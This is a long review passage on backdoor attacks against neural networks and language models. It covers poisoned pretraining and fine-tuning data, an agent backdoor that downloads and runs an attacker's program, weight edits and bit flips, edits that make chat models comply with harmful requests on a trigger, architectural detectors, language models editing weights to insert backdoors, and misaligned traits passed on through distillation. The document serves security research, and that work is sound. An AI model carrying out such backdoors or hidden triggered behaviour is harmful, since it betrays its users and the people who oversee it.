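In earlier experiments on poisoning the pre-training of language models, researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

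Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The number of documents needed for this behaviour was therefore between 100 and 250, and it did not grow noticeably with the size of the model or the corpus.

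The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. In a corpus of N tokens, the poisoning rate is

ρ = 420,000 / N

and halves each time the corpus doubles. An attacker who needed a fixed 0.1% would have to supply more documents in proportion to N.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
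| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

At Graf and colleagues' success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, mostly because many pages have no comments. An attacker who could pick out pages with open comment sections would need to try roughly 6,300. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the number of pages needed for this backdoor, because Graf and colleagues tested insertions of about 37 words, far shorter than Souly's documents, and found that automatic rewriting of training text removes gibberish attacks.

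To test whether the result held for behaviours other than gibberish, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In another test, they gave the model only poisoned batches at three points in its training, the last after four times as much clean data as the first. At each point, the attack reached a high success rate after about four batches of 1,024 examples, or some 4,000 examples in total. The number needed is therefore not 250 for every behaviour and every arrangement of the poisoned data.

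### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

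The word "near-constant" allows for a slight increase. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

for n training examples, β of them poisoned. By this equation, a dataset 100 times larger, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. They warn that other equations could fit the data about as well. The step size, which the victim chooses, had a much larger effect. As they reduced it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

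*SilentCall* confirms that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data when the planted behaviour is a hidden tool call. Near the minimum number needed, whether a run learned the backdoor was a matter of chance.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps, and how quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread out. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples lowered the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training of this kind lowered it almost to zero in Pythia.

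They acknowledge that they did not show a backdoor surviving from pre-training through realistic later training, and that they studied only a few simple behaviours. More complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent, might need more data. They also note that researchers know less about how an attacker would get poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset than into web text.

### An agent poisoned before it could use tools

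A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one of those more complex behaviours in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the 100-billion-token pre-training corpus, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Many of the poisoned documents stated in ordinary technical prose that the trigger calls for this command. These documents contained no sample conversation for the model to imitate, and pre-training text has no labels to check.

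At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisoned text came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly's 250 documents. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. This measure is looser than the usual attack success rate. At the lowest rate tested, 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command on some prompts.

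These figures show that 250 is a poor guide to what a harder behaviour requires, especially one that must survive further training. They don't refute a near-constant count, since Hu and colleagues kept the corpus the same size for all their models. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues, however, found that larger models were worse at retaining a planted preference between two companies after fine-tuning, but that preference had no trigger and so was not a backdoor.

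The more effective trigger in Hu's experiments was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so a user there could activate the backdoor with an ordinary request, without the attacker having to supply the trigger after deployment.

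## Direct changes to weights and architecture

Pure direct model modification involves no training on poisoned examples. The attacker may take an honestly trained road-sign classifier and change some numbers in its checkpoint, which replaces θ with θ′. Or the attacker may add a few lines to the network's code, which replaces f with f′, and leave the training to someone honest. Either way, an auditor could check every image in D without finding a stop sign with a sticker. The attacker needs write access to the checkpoint, the code, or the memory of the computer running the model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to read and change a model's parameters as a separate kind of access from the ability to add training data.

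### Searching for harmful weights

An attacker can look for a harmful change to the weights by trial, without knowing what any single weight does. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (2018), Dumford and Scheirer treated the insertion of a backdoor as a search of this kind. They started from a pretrained network that recognises people, perturbed its weights in different ways, and compared the resulting networks. The attacker picks a few impostors whom the network should wrongly accept, and wants to

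maximise T_fp and minimise |A₀ − A₁|

Here T_fp is the rate at which the network accepts the chosen impostors, A₀ is its accuracy on all other inputs before the change, and A₁ is that accuracy afterwards. Together they measure whether θ′ meets the two conditions. The impostor's appearance is the trigger, so the impostor doesn't need to wear special glasses.

The search needs images to measure both quantities but does not train the network on them. The second quantity can miss many changes in the network's answers. If a perturbation causes ten new mistakes and corrects ten old ones, A₁ equals A₀ although twenty answers have changed.

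### Eighty-four bits in memory

The targeted bit trojan modifies a model that is already in use. The attacker flips bits of the model's weights in the computer's main memory. *TBT* (2019), which introduced the attack, tested it on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Flipping 84 of the model's 88 million weight bits made it classify 92% of test images as the attacker's chosen class when the trigger was present.

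So few bits can matter because some change a weight much more than others. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights stored in 88 million bits, or eight bits per weight. In the usual format for signed eight-bit integers, the last bit is worth 1 and the first is worth −128, so flipping the last bit of 5 gives 4, but flipping the first gives −123. An attacker who calculates which weights influence the target class, and which of their bits to flip, can therefore achieve with 84 flips what random errors almost never would.

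*Aegis* (2023), a paper on defending networks against such attacks, compares the targeted bit trojan with ProFlip and TA-LBF. The targeted bit trojan and ProFlip both plant backdoors, but the bit trojan changes only the final layer, while ProFlip can change any layer. TA-LBF edits weights in the same way as the other two, but it isn't a backdoor attack because it uses no trigger and makes the network misclassify one particular input. A classification based on what the attacker alters therefore needs a separate check for whether a backdoor is present.

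Flipping bits in memory leaves the checkpoint on disk unchanged. If the operator restarts the program and it reloads the weights from disk, the backdoor disappears and the attacker has to flip the bits again. A backdoor added by editing the checkpoint itself remains after a restart.

### Storing an association in a layer

Unlike bit flips and random search, model editing relies on a theory of what some of the weights do. Language models contain feed-forward blocks, each with two weight matrices. In this theory, the first matrix turns the current context into a list of numbers called the key, k, and the second matrix, W, turns the key into another list called the value, v = Wk. If the key represents "the CEO of Apple", the value makes the model more likely to output "Tim Cook". Researchers developed model editing to correct or update such facts without retraining.

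A backdoor is also an association, between a trigger and an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, used model editing to install one. The simplest edit of this type shows why it can leave other behaviour alone. Suppose the trigger produces the key k_b and the attacker wants it to retrieve the value v_b. Adding the matrix

Δ = (v_b − W k_b) k_bᵀ / (k_bᵀ k_b)

to W achieves this exactly, since (W + Δ)k_b = v_b. For any other key k, the output moves by

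Δk = (v_b − W k_b) (k_b · k) / (k_b · k_b)

The size of the change depends on k_b · k, the overlap between the two keys. A key with no overlap still retrieves its original value, but one similar to the trigger's key retrieves a value close to the attacker's. A stealthy edit therefore requires a trigger whose key differs from those of ordinary text. BadEdit uses strings such as "tq", which also seldom appear by accident.

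A fact usually needs one key, but a trigger should work in any sentence, and the sentence around it changes its key. BadEdit therefore collects several keys for the same trigger in a matrix K_b, with the matching values in V_b, and looks for a change Δ that makes

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

small. K and V stand for associations that the model already has. The first term penalises damage to them, and the second penalises failure to install the backdoor. The team approximated the solution, because solving for both terms together proved extremely difficult.

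They tested the method on two open language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table gives their results for GPT2-XL on the task of judging whether a film review is positive. It compares the method with an ordinary poisoning attack, in which they trained the whole model on a dataset with half its examples poisoned.

| | BadEdit | Training on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the task | 15 | 67,349 |
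| Time | 120 seconds | 7,780 seconds |
| Weights changed | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.29% |
| Exact answers on an unrelated task (44.50% before the attack) | 44.30% | 31.60% |

Both attacks nearly always work, but the edit takes fewer resources and has milder side effects. The comparison may exaggerate the side effects of training, because an attacker could poison far less than half of the data. But even with only 15 examples, training damaged the unrelated task while reaching a success rate of 73.65%.

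Across four tasks and both models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, BadEdit's success rate was between 96.4% and 100% before any further tuning, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In open-ended conversation, the edit changed the sentiment of GPT-J's answers on 1.88% of topics when no trigger was present. After the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on clean data for the two classification tasks, the attack still succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered inputs. Both models are old, however. Li, Liu and colleagues found in 2026 tests that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones.

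### An edit that uses poisoned examples

BadEdit uses poisoned data. The attacker takes 15 examples of the target task, makes copies with the trigger inserted and the label changed, and calculates K_b and V_b from those copies. BadEdit also uses optimisation, because both V_b and Δ are solutions to optimisation problems. Therefore, neither the absence of data nor the absence of optimisation can define direct model modification.

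The edit differs from training because the attacker calculates a change to a few chosen matrices instead of running a training procedure on the examples. The distinction is a fine one, since fine-tuning the same matrices on the same examples would count as training. In both cases, the victim would download a checkpoint with a backdoor in those matrices and would never see the examples.

Authors disagree about whether some attacks count as data poisoning or direct model modification. The BadEdit paper divides most existing attacks into data poisoning and weight poisoning. It classifies RIPPLe, which fine-tunes a pretrained language model on poisoned examples, as weight poisoning. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) lists the same attack under training-data poisoning.

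### Steering a model from inside its weights

Some attackers want a chat model to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Earlier weight edits for this purpose linked the trigger to an agreeable opening such as "Sure". Yin, Han and colleagues point out in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) that a model may begin this way and still refuse or give harmless advice.

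Their alternative builds on activation steering. A model's internal activations differ in a fairly consistent direction between requests it answers and requests it refuses. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs makes it more compliant, but this affects every input and requires control of the running program. Yin and colleagues instead put the shift into the weights, in a form that only the trigger activates. To keep it inactive otherwise, they restricted the edit to directions that have almost no overlap with the activations on clean prompts. As with k_b · k in the simple edit, the output doesn't change when there is no overlap.

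On one set of harmful requests, the unedited Llama-2-7b-chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests without the trigger and to none with it. After Yin and colleagues' edit, the model gave harmful answers to 60.0% of requests with the trigger and 1.0% without it. An older editing method reached 60.1% with the trigger, but its answers more often began by complying and then contained nothing harmful. On another set, Yin and colleagues' edit succeeded on 80.1% of triggered requests, compared with 52.5% for the best of the other methods tested.

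They calibrated the edit with 10,000 harmless prompts and 256 harmful ones, many times more texts than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The number of examples an attacker needs is therefore also a poor guide to whether an attack is data poisoning or direct model modification.

### Language models as editors

In all of these edits, human researchers chose the layer and the formula. In late 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could make those choices themselves. They gave five language models the weights of a small neural network and a written description of the backdoor to insert. The language models could inspect and change the weights, but they received no examples of the task and could not run the network or compute gradients, which training uses to adjust weights.

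The targets were a simple network that reads handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters that sorts news articles by subject. The figures below are attack success rates after the edit.

| Editor | Digits | Photographs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.88% |
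| Kimi K3 | 100% | 100% | 0.94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.45% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.29% | 0.99% |

GPT-6 Astra changed six weights in the digit network, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.99%. In the news classifier, it changed 0.02% of the weights. Among the four successful edits to the photograph classifier, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights but reduced clean accuracy from 91.96% to 69.47%, while GPT-6 Astra's left it at 90.53%. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the editing attempts, so the table describes the returned models but can't be used to estimate how often a new request would succeed.

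These edits come closest to creating a backdoor without data. The attacker still has to describe the trigger and the target, and the editor has to work out from the weights alone how the network processes them.

A cheaper editor did much better with feedback. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run the target models and check its edits against several hundred labelled reviews. In 18 sessions on three small language models, the finished edits had an average success rate of 99.2%, and 97.6% on reviews from a different website. A session took 16.5 minutes on average and cost $1.74. DeepSeek had failed on the news classifier in Wang's experiment, so the feedback probably explains the improvement, although the two teams also used different targets and triggers.

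In Liu's sessions, models from the first editing attempts often reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger. The editor used feedback to reduce these errors, on average for each model family, from between 25 and 55 percentage points to less than four. In one session, the final edit changed a single neuron, or 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights.

In 17 of the 18 sessions the editor chose the last block of the network. In *BadEdit*, however, edits to the last five layers of GPT2-XL worked markedly less well than edits to the middle layers. The position of the trigger may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues put the trigger directly before the answer, while BadEdit's trigger could appear anywhere in the text, so its effect had to travel to the point where the model gives its answer. A language model moves information from one word to later ones only in its attention layers,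 and few of those remain after an edit near the end of the network.

The difference |A₀ − A₁| can hide changes that cancel out. On clean reviews from the other website, the edits to one model changed about 46 of some 4,000 test predictions. Errors rose on one class of reviews, positive or negative, and fell on the other, so overall accuracy changed by only 0.09 percentage points.

### Code that detects the trigger

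An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the calculation that uses them, for example by adding a module. In *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024), the added module compares the words of the input with a list of triggers. When it finds one, it adds random noise to the model's internal values, which makes the model's answers worse. The module can be attached at four or more different points in the network.

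Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, made their addition look more like an ordinary part of an image classifier. They altered a pooling layer, which shrinks the output of earlier layers to a fixed size, and connected it directly to the input image. In simplified form, the altered network computes

f′_θ(x) = c_θ(p_θ(x) + d(x))

where p_θ stands for the layers before the connection, c_θ for the layers after it, and d for a detector. The original network is the same without d. The detector gives zero for a clean image and very large numbers for an image with the trigger, which swamp the output of p_θ and make the classifier's answer wrong. It consists of fixed arithmetic on the pixels and has no weights.

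Suppose the victim discards the supplier's weights and retrains the network from random weights on clean data. Since the detector d outputs d(x) = 0 for every training image, f′_θ(x) = f_θ(x) for any θ. The loss and every training step are therefore the same as in the unmodified architecture, and the victim ends up with the same weights that architecture would have produced, in a network that still contains d. Training can't remove the detector, which has no weights to adjust, and it doesn't adjust the other layers to counteract it because the training images never trigger it.

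This argument depends on a detector that does not respond to ordinary images. Bober-Irizar and colleagues first tried one that responded to a white square of three by three pixels, but many photographs contain small white areas. Each false detection raises the loss, so training can adjust the other weights to counteract the detector. Their improved version detects a tiny checkerboard. It multiplies a measure of brightness in a small region by a measure of darkness, and the product is large only if the region contains both bright and dark pixels.

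The detector also has to receive the original image, because after the image has passed through several layers with unknown weights, no fixed calculation can determine whether it contained the checkerboard.

### Results after retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared three attacks on the image classifier VGG-11: their own architectural backdoor, the poisoned data of BadNets, and handcrafted backdoors, for which an attacker edits a trained network's weights by hand. In the simplest test, the victim used the supplied model unchanged to sort photographs into ten classes. The architectural backdoor lowered accuracy from 80.2% on clean images to 10.0% on triggered ones, the level of random guessing. BadNets did about as well, and the handcrafted attack lowered accuracy to 19.6%. The researchers trained each attack 50 times and reported the best version, because a supplier could also choose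 the best version before publishing a model.

In another test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs and the victim fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and the architectural backdoor remained. Unlike the handcrafted backdoor, BadEdit's backdoor survived clean fine-tuning. The two experiments used very different networks and tasks, so neither result holds for weight edits in general.

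In the hardest test, the victim reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The trigger then had no more effect on the BadNets and handcrafted models than on a model that had never had a backdoor. In the network with the altered architecture, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, at most an eighth of the accuracy on clean images. The altered architecture also made the network somewhat less accurate on clean faces.

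In the examples Bober-Irizar and colleagues show, the triggered network identified everyone as Will Smith, but the attacker could not have arranged this. When training starts from random weights, nothing in the network distinguishes one output class from another, so a fixed detector lets the attacker disrupt the answer but not choose its replacement. The researchers therefore call their attack untargeted, and suggest that an attacker who wanted a particular answer would need an architecture that connects differently to different classes.

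*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that are built from common components, such as activation functions and pooling layers, and that persist after full retraining.

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) instead uses a separate generator to compute a new trigger for each input. This resembles an adversarial example, since the attacker has to alter each input separately, but the attacker has also chosen the architecture. The paper justifies the approach partly by stating that detectors like Bober-Irizar's need poisoned training data to activate them. That doesn't match the celebrity experiment, in which the victim trained the network honestly.

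### One class or two

The two-way division groups attacks that edit a model's weights with those that alter its architecture. Both leave the training data clean and require more access than posting images on a website. *Backdoor Learning* (Li et al.) accordingly classifies them as two branches of non-poisoning-based attacks.

Other authors separate changes to weights from changes to architecture. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists data, weights and architecture as three places to insert a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, covers weight manipulations and architecture backdoors under separate headings.

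Bober-Irizar and colleagues group attacks by where the backdoor sits in the finished model. They describe most existing backdoors as changes to the trained weights, which an attacker can make directly by editing them or indirectly by poisoning the data. The stranger who poisons the data with stickered stop signs therefore belongs to the same class as the person who edits a checkpoint, while the person who alters the architecture belongs to another. This grouping is more useful than the two-way division for predicting what happens when the victim replaces part of the model.

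| What the victim does with the supplied model | Backdoor in the weights | Backdoor in the architecture, with a fixed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it unchanged | Remains | Remains |
| Fine-tunes it on clean data | May fade or remain | Remains |
| Keeps the code and trains new weights on clean data | Disappears | Remains |
| Keeps the weights and loads them into trusted code | Remains | Disappears |

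The last row follows from the formula for f′. The detector has no weights of its own, so the supplied weights fit the original architecture f, and on clean images f gives the same answers as f′. A victim who suspects the supplier but doesn't know what the supplier altered would have to replace both the weights and the code.

Changes to weights and changes to architecture also differ in how easily a victim could notice them. Like Gu and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume that a customer who specified the architecture would notice if a hired training platform changed it. For a model that the victim downloads, they assume the attacker can change everything except how the victim later runs it. Even a customer who specified the architecture might miss a change because, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out, people routinely copy model definitions from open-source projects, and several slightly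 different versions of standard architectures such as ResNet are already in circulation. A reviewer can still read the code and question a line that connects the input image to a late layer, but would find nothing comparable in a checkpoint with six altered weights.

Some backdoors that involve the architecture do not survive retraining, although *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes survival as a general property. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used an automatic search to find architectures that were sensitive to a trigger, but the effect was too weak to change many predictions, and training removed it within a few passes through the data. Gu and colleagues' thought experiment adds a small network that detects a yellow square and overrides the road-sign classifier. This backdoor needs changes to both the architecture f and the weights θ, because the small network relies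 on learned weights. If the victim reset every weight and trained on clean images, the small network would remain but would no longer detect the square.

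## When a supplier trains a model on poisoned data

Suppose a supplier downloads a clean road-sign classifier and fine-tunes it on a set D of correctly labelled photographs and a set P of stickered stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. Training starts from the clean weights and produces θ′ = A(D ∪ P; f, r), which the supplier publishes on a model hub. The victim downloads θ′ but never sees D, P or the training run.

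If attacks are classified by what the attacker altered, this is data poisoning, because the backdoor comes from the mislabelled photographs and the training code may be standard. If they are classified by who ran the training, the supplier belongs with the hired trainer rather than the stranger who posts pictures online. If they are classified by what the victim receives, the case is the same as an edited checkpoint, since both arrive as a file of weights. A strict definition of data poisoning, under which the attacker has no access to the training run or the model, excludes the supplier.

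A supplier who runs the training has an advantage over an attacker who can only poison the victim's data. The supplier chooses the step size, which made a large difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, while the other attacker has to accept whatever the victim uses. The supplier can also measure the attack success rate before publishing anything, and can discard a failed run and start again.

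### BadNets as an attack by a supplier

Researchers usually cite *BadNets* as the standard data poisoning attack, but its threat model has only two parties, a user who wants a network and a trainer who provides it. In the outsourced version, the user specifies the architecture and gets back trained weights that must reach a required accuracy, which might come from a service agreement or a simpler model the user trained in-house. In the transfer learning version, the user downloads a trained model from an online repository and adapts it to a new task. Neither version involves an outsider who adds poisoned images to a dataset that the victim then uses for training.

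Gu and colleagues assumed that the trainer could change the training procedure in any way, for example by adding poisoned samples, changing the learning rate or batch size, or setting the returned weights by hand. Earlier work on poisoning typically assumed an attacker who influences a fixed share of the data and can't change the training algorithm. Gu and colleagues explained that this assumption suits models people can train themselves, but deep networks take so much computation that people outsource the training.

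They also used this freedom in some of the digit experiments, where the training error did not converge on the poisoned images until they changed the step size and the batch size. An attacker who could only contribute images would have had to rely on the victim's settings.

In the transfer learning experiment, a user takes the backdoored classifier for US signs and retrains its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger correctly. A network that started from a US classifier without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. To make the trigger reduce accuracy more, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the backdoored US network that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their input weights by a factor k before the user received the model.

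| Factor k | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The best-known poisoning paper plants a backdoor with poisoned images, then strengthens it by multiplying chosen weights by 20. That multiplication is direct model modification, so the backdoor belongs to both classes of the two-way division.

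In *Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the BadNets attacker as releasing the poisoned training set to victims, who train their own models on it. That attack can work, but Gu and colleagues studied a different one. Li and colleagues correctly reason that an attack designed for someone who controls only a dataset also works for someone who controls a training platform or a model. The reverse doesn't follow, because an attack that succeeded when the attacker ran the training may depend on settings that a dataset publisher can't choose.

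Other early papers also treat the supplier as the attacker. In *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), the attacker is a vendor of trained networks, because the buyer knows nothing about how the vendor trained them. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) describes a malicious publisher who can use either weight perturbation or dataset poisoning.

### The Trojaning Attack

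TrojanNN, which surveys classify differently, is a harder case because its attacker has no dataset to poison. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) explains how someone with only a finished model can still retrain it.

To attack a face-recognition network, the attacker chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and an internal neuron that responds strongly to the pixels in that area. An algorithm then adjusts the colours inside the logo to raise the neuron's value, in one example from 0.1 to 10. Without this adjustment, the logo would excite many neurons slightly, and linking it to the target output would take large weight changes that damage the network's normal behaviour.

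Next, the attacker needs substitutes for the missing photographs. The algorithm starts from an average of faces in an unrelated public dataset and changes its pixels until the network classifies the image as person B with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like B, but the network learns from it much as it would from a real photograph. The attacker then retrains the network on two copies of each image, one unaltered and labeled B, the other with the trigger added and labeled A, the person the network should identify whenever the trigger appears. Retraining changes only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output.

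Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked five networks. Four recognised faces, speech, age and the attitude of a sentence, and the fifth steered a simulated car. On average, the retrained networks made 2.35% more errors on the original test data. When the trigger was added to the same data, they gave the attacker's answer 96.58% of the time. The attack took minutes to hours, while training such a network from scratch took weeks or months.

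*Backdoor Learning* counts the retraining in Liu, Ma and colleagues' attack as poisoning, although the developer's training data stayed clean. The attacker never saw that data and derived the poisoned examples from the model's weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues distinguish their attack from earlier ones that required access to the training data and control of the original training. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues classify it separately from BadNets, although in both original papers the attacker gives the victim a finished model.

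*Backdoor Learning* also calls the attack "black-box", meaning the attacker can't see the training set. In much of the security literature, an attacker who can read every weight has white-box access, so a reader who knows only the survey's label could easily underestimate the access this attack requires.

### Access to data or control of training

Benchmarks for language models have the same ambiguity. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into data poisoning, weight poisoning, hidden state attacks (which steer a model's internal activations) and chain-of-thought attacks (which tamper with the reasoning steps that lead to an answer). In the paper's table of what each attacker needs, the data poisoner has access to the training data but not to the weights or other internal information, but in the text the same attacker has "full control over the training process". The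 paper's threat model fits the text better, since it includes adversaries who train backdoored models locally and release them on Hugging Face, a public model hub.

Their training formula also describes an attack by a supplier. Like the one in *Backdoor Learning*, it multiplies the loss on triggered examples by a factor λ. A supplier can set λ to any value, but someone who only contributes examples has to get more triggered examples into the data to give the backdoor more weight.

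For the data poisoning class, Li, Huang and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves, so their results show what a supplier can achieve. With a single word as the trigger, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the planted refusal on 94.5% of triggered prompts and 2.5% of others. A victim who trained on the same data with similar settings would probably get a similar model, but the experiment doesn't show how much the settings could differ before the result changed. The researchers rate data poisoning as more practical than weight poisoning. If the data poisoner really needs full control of training, the reason can't be that data poisoning requires only limited access.

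In BackdoorLLM, weight poisoning is a broad class that includes manipulating gradients and modifying the loss function, both of which happen during training. An attack in which a supplier adds poisoned examples and also modifies the loss function would therefore count as both data poisoning and weight poisoning.

Newer work also combines data poisoning with access to the model. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) write that attackers typically insert backdoors through poisoned data, but they assume an attacker with white-box access at training time and state that inserting a backdoor requires at least partial access to the model. Yet Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would work for an attacker with no access to the model, provided that the documents got into the training corpus.

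### What the usual label predicts

It still makes sense to call the supplier's attack data poisoning, because the term describes how the backdoor got into the weights, which are what the victim can examine. If the supplier uses standard training code, θ′ is the same model the victim would have got by training on D ∪ P with the same settings and random choices. A method that recognises the backdoor in one model must therefore recognise it in the other.

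Training on poisoned data also leaves traces in the network. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign network, perhaps because its stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, but they found the three groups of neurons near the end of its convolutional layers. An attacker who edits a few weights by hand need not produce either pattern.

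Classifying a backdoor attack as data poisoning or direct model modification is less predictive when the supplier's training was unusual. A supplier can retrain only some of the layers, as in the Trojaning Attack, or multiply selected weights after training. The classification also doesn't determine whether a backdoor will survive clean fine-tuning. Among backdoors made by direct modification, BadEdit's survived it, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues' handcrafted one did not.

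A more serious objection is that the term "data poisoning" suggests cleaning the data, but this victim has no dataset to inspect or clean. In Li and colleagues' comparison of what defenders control, a victim who adopts someone else's dataset controls the data, the training schedule, the model and its inputs. A victim who adopts someone else's model controls neither the data nor the schedule, and can modify the model only if the supplier provides its files and not just access through an online service.

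Gu and colleagues note that models in online repositories typically come with a training set, but a malicious supplier would publish D and leave out P. To check whether D alone produced the weights, the victim would have to repeat the training, which is the work that downloading a model was meant to avoid. The usual label, which is based on what the supplier altered, is therefore more useful to a researcher who studies the weights than to someone choosing a defence, who has more use for knowing what the victim receives.

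### Harmless-looking data from a compromised model

Even a victim who has the dataset may find no sign of poisoning in it. A supplier can generate training data with a compromised model, remove everything suspicious and release the rest. The victim then trains another model on this data. Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to build smaller or cheaper models.

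Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the experimental design in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers give the teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, by instruction or fine-tuning. The teacher then writes number sequences, code or reasoning steps, and a filter removes any reference to the trait. A student trained on the filtered data names the teacher's favourite animal more often than a control student trained on data from an unmodified model. Misaligned behaviour passed to students in the same way.

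In the original experiments, the trait passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + u, where θ₀ is the base model and u a small change that creates the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Ju. A student that starts from θ₀ and takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by

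u_S = η JᵀJu, so that u · u_S = η ‖Ju‖² ≥ 0

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are about. This holds only for small changes and a first step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait. If the student has a different starting point, J is a different matrix, and the calculation gives no reason to expect the two changes to point in similar directions.

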